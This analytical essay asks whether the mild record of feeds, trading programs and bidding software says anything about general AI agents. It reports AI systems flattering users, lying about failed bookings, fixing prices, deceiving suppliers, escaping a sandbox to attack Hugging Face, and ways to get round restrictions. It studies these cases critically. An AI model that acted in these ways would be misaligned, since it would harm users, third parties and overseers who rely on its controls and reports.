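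In February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll. The Commission thought constant new content could put users in "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram and suggested that Meta make its recommendations less focused on engagement (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*).

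The European Commission's finding of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, deals most directly with ranking. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the algorithm recommends. It considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, and test its algorithm regularly. All these remedies would change how the ranker chooses a list without limiting which lists it can produce. The Commission also found that tapping "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells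 TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But the procedure is slow: the Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding on addictive design. At the end of November 2026 it made promises by Meta legally binding, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The investigation into addictive design was still open, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

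The Act may change how feeds work, but it cannot explain much of their record so far, because the Commission has not yet made a final decision against a platform over how it ranks posts.

### Planning, leaving and the verdict on feeds

Short-sighted optimization is a plausible reason feeds did not do more harm. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that looked further ahead did more damage with the same six options, as this explanation predicts. But no comparable experiment on a real feed has changed only how far ahead the recommender looks.

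The explanation also covers only the ranker, and not the engineers and creators who learn over months or years what gets attention.

Freedom to leave protects users less when the algorithm runs a feed. People who close an account lose touch with friends who stay, and they can only leave in response to harm they notice. Leaving also doesn't protect third parties. A Rohingya villager without a Facebook account could still be harmed by what other people did after reading their feeds.

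Moderation reduced some of the harm from feeds, but companies applied it late and unevenly, and sometimes withdrew it. It was weakest in Myanmar, where the harm was greatest. Two other limits probably did more to prevent a larger catastrophe. The rankers did not plan, and their lists could do serious damage only when readers or creators acted on them. We cannot separate the effects of these two limits from the evidence, since almost every deployed ranker has had both.

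### Prices, bids and the freedom to refuse

The buyer's freedom to go elsewhere best explains why some pricing programs did much more harm than others, even though all of them output only a number. Buyers could ignore the $23 million book, but renters had few ways to avoid software that many landlords used.

Outside checks did less to limit the damage, because the rent settlements came late and most of the new laws don't cover programs that learn separately. The effect of weak optimization is unclear, because simulated sellers kept prices high partly by failing to find a profitable price cut.

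Advertisers who use automated bidding can switch the software off, and the auction limits how much value they lose. Neither safeguard protects people who are never shown a job advertisement, because they do not know what they have missed. Outside researchers had to discover the skew in who saw these advertisements.

### How narrow outputs make checks easier

Narrow outputs and outside checks may both have limited the harm in the same case, because they limit different factors that multiply to give the total. If narrow outputs keep the harm per order at £50 instead of £5,000, and an alarm stops the program after one minute instead of 100, each safeguard makes the total a hundred times smaller, and together they make it 10,000 times smaller. Removing either one would increase the total a hundredfold, so it makes no sense to ask which did more.

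Narrow outputs can also make checks possible. Every order specifies a share, a quantity and usually a price, so a broker's software can compare it with a limit almost instantly. An exchange can count, cap and pause orders, and can often reverse trades by returning the shares and the money. Knight's $2 million limit could have covered everything the faulty router did, because every order it filled added to a position. If the router could also have borrowed money or written to customers, Knight would have needed other checks for those actions.

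Outputs of one fixed kind can still be hard to check. A feed's lists are as uniform as a trader's orders, and software can easily count the posts in them, but the harm depends on what the posts mean, who reads them and what those readers do next. Facebook therefore needed fact-checkers to judge individual posts. It can remove a post from a feed, but it cannot make people who have already read the post forget it.

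Even for orders, checking each one separately is not enough. Most of the orders that contributed to the May 2010 crash would probably have passed a broker's tests, because each was reasonable by itself. The five-second pause was triggered by the combined effect of all orders for one contract. The exchange could do this because every E-mini order passed through its computers. Nobody has a comparable view of what a feed's readers do after they close the app.

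## The same kind of metric pursued with words and tools

Text is much harder to check than an order to buy shares. Companies and researchers have set language models to pursue approval, sales and test scores, much as feeds pursue clicks and bidding software pursues returns. Some of these models could only write, while others could also spend money or run code.

### A chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear

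On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI trains a model by rating its answers and adjusting it so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to the company's early assessment, the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

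Suppose a man asks whether to quit his job to sell a product that nobody has bought yet. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while an enthusiastic one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30 percent of the rating, the frank answer wins 0.71 to 0.62. If they make up 50 percent, the enthusiastic answer wins 0.70 to 0.65. These invented numbers show how a signal that is harmless at a low weight can reverse the result at a higher one.

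Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response came partly from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were the problem.

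By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The new action in this case is writing an answer for one person. A feed can show a flattering post only if somebody has written it, and the post will rarely be about the reader. A chatbot can praise a user's own business plan, using details he just typed. OpenAI did not estimate how much harm the update caused, and it had changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be only partly responsible.

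### Two users in a hundred

An experiment can isolate the effect of user ratings better than a product launch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, the researchers collected ratings of the model's latest answers and used those ratings to train it further.

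The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of the conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs or commit violence if they rewarded it for doing so. In another setting, users asked for help booking a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

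Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst habits, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from background information about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Harm of this kind is easy to miss. A tester who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained on this population from the original. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy-style conversations.

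The false booking was possible because the model could state something untrue to a person who could not check it. An ordinary booking website displays an error when a booking fails and cannot invent a confirmation. The model could also write different advice for each kind of user.

It did so without planning far ahead. Each therapy-style conversation had only one reply, and in the other settings training looked at most two replies ahead. Short-sighted optimization may have limited the harm from feeds, but it gives less protection when the system can write the next message itself. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable, so they could not tell whether planning further ahead would have made things worse.

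All the users were simulated. Those who asked for advice about a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, always had a good experience if they went ahead, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Their results show that training on ratings can find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested three metrics that resemble those of advertisers and feeds: sales, votes and engagement. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and twenty readers simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred.

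The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. The table shows the results of one method, in which they also trained the model to predict what the readers had thought of each version. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

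| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. But deception was less closely linked to success than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more often, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate.

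The abstract's 6.3 percent increase in sales and 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, so the trade-off looks tidier there than in the full results. The method with the larger sales gain raised deceptive pitches by 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populist language.

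Most of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14 percent rise amounts to about 3 more deceptive pitches in every 1,000. A company that sent a million pitches, each to a different person, would deceive about 3,200 more people. The increase was much larger for Qwen's posts, with about 31 more in every 1,000 containing disinformation.

In one of the deceptive pitches, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The model could add a false claim because it wrote the text, whereas automated bidding software can only do things like pay more to show an existing advertisement to a likely buyer.

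El and Zou checked part of their result by asking people which product description would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive. It does not show that deception made them more persuasive, because the participants only chose between descriptions.

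### A vending machine business with an email account

A model that runs a business can break promises as well as make false claims. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and answers customers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model on its bank balance at the end of the year. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

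Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes the instruction in the simulation as maximizing profits "at all costs". A Claude model that ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office had a milder instruction, to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products", according to the company's *Project Vend*. Some of the ruthlessness in the simulation may therefore come from the instruction.

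Futurism covers a test from February 2026, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers the June test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports the July results, and the business magazine Inc. Russia covers them in more detail. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the September results.

| Test in 2026 | Price-fixing | Other misconduct |
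|---|---|---|
| February: Claude Opus 4.6 and rivals | Opus 4.6 organized a cartel, and bottled water rose to $3 | Opus 4.6 steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| June: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it | Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist |
| July: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena runs | Opus 5 invented cheaper offers and ignored customers who were due refunds |
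| September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | All three deceived suppliers |

In the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, which cost the models $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, Sol set its own price at $2.14. If three machines each sold 10 bottles a day at the agreed price, each would earn $6.50, while a machine that took all 30 sales at $2.14 would earn $19.20. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement. Over the test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

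In September, Opus 5.5 gave suppliers invented price histories and denied terms it had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol ended its solo runs with $14,428 on average, second only to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Opus 5, the most active price-fixer, had averaged $11,182 in July, so a model could earn more without fixing prices.

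These models could deceive suppliers because they had email, whereas a program that outputs only a price cannot describe an imaginary competitor. It is less clear that banning email between rivals would bring fixed prices down, because simple pricing programs have kept prices high in simulations without communicating. Email may even make price-fixing easier to prosecute, since a message that proposes a minimum price is evidence of an agreement.

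Earlier Claude models that ran real shops mostly harmed whoever funded them. In December 2025, one Claude agent ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices with $1,000, while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. People in the office could see what the business was doing. In the Arena, nobody was in a position to stop a cartel. Inc. Russia reports that the simulated management accepted the models' complaints but never intervened.

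### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tests with reduced safeguards to measure how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around both restrictions. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

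Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

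Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test, rather than by a wish to steal the answers. Many of the agents faced tasks that had no honest solution. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them get past that check.

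The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and the company says the attack did not raise any scores. The score was a proxy for skill at finding software flaws, and the agents were acting on a mistaken idea of how it worked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in the channel.

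The attack ended for several reasons. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The agents had also found little to help them trick the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers from its systems and replaced the affected credentials. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

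OpenAI learned of the connection only on 20 July. Its agents had meanwhile returned to the company's own network, and a security alert on 19 July prompted staff to begin stopping the remaining test runs. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use an unauthorized channel and reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious it was. Almost two months passed between the first sighting of this behaviour and the decision to stop the runs, compared with the 45 minutes Knight Capital's staff took to stop their router.

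The damage was limited. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

This harm was possible because the agents could run code on a computer connected to other computers, whereas Knight's router could only place orders. OpenAI had tried to rule out attacks on outside companies. The basic bound, which limits harm to the worst outcome of the available actions, was little help because the agents had more actions available than OpenAI believed.

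Why the agents acted is less certain than what happened. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied partly on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reveal their motives. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

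### More actions or more ability

From the flattering chatbot to the break-in, the harm became more serious and the set of actions grew, but the models, metrics and instructions also differed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run code and were very good at it, while a feed ranker given the same tools could not have used them.

Some evidence suggests that models do not need great ability to deceive. The models that lied about bookings and invented silicone watch cases were small and far weaker than the models of 2026. But they could write fluently, which is an ability as well as an action. Giving an email account to a model that cannot write a sensible message formally adds an action, but barely changes what the model can do.

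The model also matters when the available actions stay the same. OpenAI ran its cyber tests on several models, but one internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents used each model. OpenAI also says the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so persistence probably mattered along with skill.

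In Vending-Bench, more capable models did not always behave worse. Andon Labs reports that the deceptive bargaining of earlier Claude models had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 but returned in Fable 5. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena run, while its successor Opus 5.5 joined none. The prices, products and email accounts were much the same, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained the models. The opponents also changed, which could explain part of the difference, since a cartel needs willing partners.

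Another weakness of simulations is that a model may behave differently when it knows that nothing is real. The models in the July test knew they were in a simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as traps, placed only small orders and finished twelfth.

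A model that knows it is being tested might lie more freely to a supplier who doesn't exist, or it might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do. He and his colleagues also think Vending-Bench provides individual observations that are too weak to rank models by honesty.

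### An experiment that would separate them

A fair test would keep the model and metric the same and change only the permitted actions. Vending-Bench could be adapted for this. In the narrowest version, the model would set prices while an ordinary program ordered the stock. A second version would let the model email suppliers, and a third would also let it email rivals. The prompt, the starting money and the amount of reasoning would stay the same. The software would have to block the forbidden actions, because a model can ignore an instruction not to take them.

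The researchers would then repeat the test with a weaker and a stronger model and measure what customers, suppliers and rivals lost. With invented results, the average loss per run might look like this:

| Permitted actions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | $100 | $120 |
| Prices and email | $150 | $900 |

Here, greater ability alone adds $20 and email alone adds $50, but the two together add $800. Almost all of the extra harm requires both, so removing the email account would make the stronger model nearly as safe as the weaker one. If the stronger model instead caused a $900 loss with or without email, removing the account would not reduce the harm.

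Such a test would need many more runs than Andon Labs usually reports. Suppose researchers ran each of the two versions six times and found a serious fraud in three of the twelve runs. Even if the permitted actions made no difference, all three frauds would fall in the same version 18 percent of the time.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Pan and colleagues varied how finely one program could control a car's acceleration, but they never gave it a new kind of action. Andon Labs runs the same models alone and in the Arena, which adds rivals and lets the models email them. Opus 5 used email to form cartels, and the three models in the September test did not, so an added action can go unused. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of email, because the Arena also adds competition. GPT-6 Sol's average balance was $10,530 there, about $3,900 less than when it ran alone. A third version,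 in which rivals competed but could not email each other, would help separate the two effects.

Williams and colleagues tried to stop their model from lying about bookings by having a second model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The trained model no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. With the metric unchanged, blocking one kind of harmful message led the model to another that was harder to detect.

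This filter changed which messages training rewarded, but the model could still write anything. Restricting its output format would be a different test. An assistant that could only display "booked" or "failed" could not talk anyone out of a trip, but it could still display the wrong word if it chose the word itself.

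## What the cases show about general agents

Nobody has yet measured cleanly how much more harm a capable model does when its action space grows, so people trying to predict how general agents will behave still turn to the longer record of feeds, trading programs and bidding software. Defenders of the Goodhart argument conclude that this record shows very little about general agents, while supporters of containment conclude that it shows how to use them safely.

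### The argument that the record shows little

The defenders' inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's reach caps the harm it can do.
2. Feeds, trading programs and bidding software had a short reach.
3. General agents have a long reach.
4. The limited harm from the narrow systems is therefore weak evidence about general agents.

An agent's reach, by definition, limits the harm it can do, but greater reach does not make great harm likely. For example, bus drivers could kill dozens of people on any working day, but almost none do.

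The claim that these algorithms could affect very little fits bidding software and Knight's router better than feeds, which can affect the world through anything their readers can do. The premise is therefore false as stated, but defenders can revise it to say that feeds needed people's cooperation to cause serious harm and that their rankers did not plan how to get it. An agent that can run code or move money needs less cooperation, so the cases still support the inference that general agents could do more harm, though less strongly.

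What a general agent can affect depends on the access it is given. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, that each run in their own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from others. Users need not approve each action, because the agent cannot affect anything outside that machine. Such an agent has an open-ended action space, but its effects stay contained as long as the isolation holds. Isolation failed in the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

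### How far the record should move a forecast

Probability theory can be used to measure how weak the evidence is. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that capable metric maximizers with wide action spaces would be catastrophic. She asks how likely it was that narrow systems would do only mild harm, meaning harm far short of a catastrophe. If wide systems are catastrophic, she puts that chance at 0.95, because narrow ones could do little either way. If wide systems are safe, she puts it at 0.98. Her new belief in catastrophe is

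(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.285 ÷ 0.971 ≈ 0.294.

Years of experience with feeds and trading programs have lowered her estimate of the chance that wide systems are dangerous from 30 percent to 29.4 percent. As the table shows, the result depends mostly on the 0.95 chance of a mild record if wide systems are dangerous. All the numbers are invented, and the table keeps the chance of a mild record if wide systems are safe at 0.98.

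| Chance of a mild record if wide systems are catastrophic | A 30 percent belief becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29.4% |
| 0.80 | 25.9% |
| 0.50 | 17.9% |
| 0.10 | 4.2% |

The bottom row describes someone who expected any strong optimizer of a flawed metric to cause disaster, no matter what it could output. The record is strong evidence against that view, but it is little evidence against the version of the Goodhart argument that predicts disaster only when the optimizer has agency and a wide choice of means.

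The reason the harm was mild also matters. If weak optimization explains it, the record is no more reassuring about agents that optimize strongly. It would be more reassuring if outside checks had prevented most of the harm and would also stop general agents. But checks that work on uniform trading orders may not work on an agent's emails and programs.

This calculation removes a reason for reassurance but does not prove danger. The 30 percent came from other arguments, and someone who started at 2 percent would end at 1.9 percent. A smoke alarm without a battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence isn't evidence either way.

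### Ruthenis on current AI and AGI

Thane Ruthenis makes a broader claim in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as general as a person's. Ruthenis is writing about language models, whose outputs are far more open-ended than those of feeds.

He argues that the classic fears concern systems that model the world and plan as people do, but with greater ability and different values. In his view, the language models of 2023 were not such systems. He accepts the evidence that they did not secretly plot, and takes it as a sign that they were not on the way to AGI. He points out that nobody would study the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from about 2000 and expect the findings to apply to language models.

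Ruthenis thought developers could make language models a thousand times larger with the same training and still not create an agent that would end the world. But he expected the limitation that prevents this to also make the models less useful, for example by keeping them from inventing new fields of science. Developers want to remove that limitation. He feared that one of them would make a small change to a design and go on believing that "AI is safe", without noticing that the change had eliminated the reason for believing it.

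That fear applies equally to narrow action spaces. A company that has run a pricing program for ten years without trouble might give it an email account and still consider it the same safe product.

One reader replied in the comments that "nearly no data" was overstated. He thought researchers could learn a good deal from current models, especially by studying some deliberately trained to misbehave. He also saw roughly a 15 percent chance that AI could automate research while doing all its complicated planning in text that people could read. A second reader thought the chance was much higher. The first reader agreed with the narrower claim that well-behaved chatbots are not much evidence about more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not be the most accurate, but maintained that nobody had good evidence that the limits of current models' thinking would carry over to AGI.

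Later events have made the broad claim harder to defend. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to pick out susceptible users, the kind of experiment the first reader had in mind. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like planning than anything a chatbot did in 2023. Ruthenis could answer that his claim covered only models trained with the methods of the time, which developers have since changed, but today's agents still provide some relevant data.

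The argument from reach does not depend on this dispute. Ruthenis makes a claim about how models think, which is hard to observe, but anyone can check that a feed ranker outputs lists.

### The argument that the record supports containment

Supporters of containment start from the same record:

1. Designers choose a system's action space.
2. The limits they chose held for years on an enormous scale.
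3. Similar limits would hold for much more capable systems.
4. Systems with limited outputs are useful enough that people will accept the limits.
5. People can therefore use capable systems safely through limited outputs.

Designers choose the format of a system's output but not how far its effects extend. They can also be wrong about which actions are available to the system, as OpenAI's case showed.

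In the cases described earlier, no ranker, order router or bidding program found a way to produce a different kind of output. But none of them was searching for one, so the cases don't show whether limits on output format would hold against a general agent that was.

The calculation used against the sceptics' reassurance therefore also counts against this inference. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that output limits would hold against a capable planner. She is 99.9 percent sure that simple rankers would have stayed within their limits if this is true, and still 99 percent sure if it is false, because simple rankers do not try to escape. Learning that simple rankers did stay within their limits raises her belief that the limits would hold against a capable planner from 50 percent to 50.2 percent.

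The case for containment therefore needs other evidence that limits can constrain capable systems and that people will keep those limits in place.

### Drexler's bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some of these services would develop new and better ones. Together, they could do anything a general agent could do, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

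To build a bridge, for example, an engineer might ask one service to draft twenty designs, another to calculate the loads and a third to estimate the costs. Each finishes its task and stops. The engineer picks a design, and no service's objective depends on whether the bridge gets built.

Drexler does not claim that agents are harmless or that nobody will build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post also raises the difficulty that people could probably use the methods behind any safe set of components to build a misaligned agent.

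Services can also cause unintended trouble when they interact, as trading programs with bounded tasks did in May 2010. The exchange could watch all the E-mini orders together, but Drexler's services would run in many companies and countries, and nobody would see all of them.

### Limiting power instead of aligning values

Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor defend limits more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, or its ability to change its environment. Power in this sense is close to reach. They write that people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, and so try to give those systems the right values. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power.

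Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods mostly from ordinary engineering. Least privilege means giving a program access only to what its task requires. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. They also recommend circuit breakers and reversible actions, which stock markets already use when they pause trading or cancel trades.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the company to lose to a less careful rival. They also acknowledge that controls can come late. They cite new curbs on trading after the flash crash as a success, but say that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

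They also doubt that a flawed goal would lead to catastrophe, because a company would let a system make important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled a factory.

One objection is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for it. Deception is harder to detect if, as the evidence from Vending-Bench suggests, a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Good behaviour in minor tasks is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in major ones.

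Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They acknowledged that AI companions and sycophantic chatbots had harmed people in ways that surprised most observers, and that they should have stressed resilience against widespread, less dramatic harms as well as catastrophes. They also became bolder about control, writing that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant trading program, for instance, would still need a broker to accept its orders.

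*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another Institute essay, opposes restricting which models companies may release, because such restrictions burden toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools. It favors investing in society's ability to withstand attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects may be gradual only at first. The same objection applies to the record of narrow systems, since a limit that held for weak systems may fail once systems pass some level of ability.

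### Four ways around a restriction

The most careful statement of how limits could fail comes from Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", leads to human extinction. They set out an argument for it in four premises:

- (A1) Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect.
- (A2) An agent with a wrongly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything there as a resource.
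- (A3) Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on that environment.
- (A4) Restrictions on the agent's actions will by default fail if the agent is powerful enough.

Kovarik and colleagues aim to work out what a formal model would need in order to test the argument. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and they assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization without claiming that anyone can build one.

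A4 is the premise that matters for containment. The argument for it rests on four ways to get around a restriction, and the cases make some of these more plausible than others.

Feeds already affect the world through people and organizations without any plan to do so. A capable system could do this on purpose, even if it could only give advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI confined to writing plans might find that the best plan is to put itself in charge, since it is one of its owner's most useful resources. Guidance in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* tells companies to plan for the possibility that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed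 users into giving them more access.

**Building tools or copies.** Unlike a program that only outputs prices, an agent that can run code could start another copy of itself somewhere with fewer restrictions. Copies would also make the agent harder to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch turns off a strong AI system, because such systems run on many computers, and that companies are therefore experimenting with layers of detection and shutdown.

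**Disabling the restriction.** Every restriction on a real system is itself part of the world, usually as software on a computer, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs. The formal bounds on harm assume a fixed list of actions, and Kovarik and colleagues consider a model with that assumption uninformative about this kind of failure.

Designers do not know everything their system's actions can lead to. The people who wrote the rules for selling E-minis and pricing a book about flies did not foresee the results, even though their programs were simple.

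Whether A4 holds depends on how much power counts as "sufficiently powerful". For some narrow outputs, the power required may be far beyond that of any system people could build. A program that sets a price as a whole number from 1 to 100 conveys at most about 6.6 bits of information each time. A thousand such prices could in theory spell out a message of about 830 characters, but only to someone who knew how to decode it. The same system could persuade people far more easily if it wrote text. Isolating a system that advises a president or a chief executive would do little to limit its reach.

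Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent that escapes one restriction still faces the others. A model that writes a fraudulent email still has to get past spam filters and a bank's payment controls, the kind of defences people have spent decades building against human criminals. This is a good reply for an agent of roughly human ability, but an agent with the unlimited power that Kovarik and colleagues assume would get past these defences too. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which kind of agent to expect.

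### Competition from less restricted agents

Even an effective restriction limits harm only while companies keep it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies will usually want to remove it. He distinguishes tools, which only supply information, such as a route on a map, from agents, which act, such as a car that drives the route itself.

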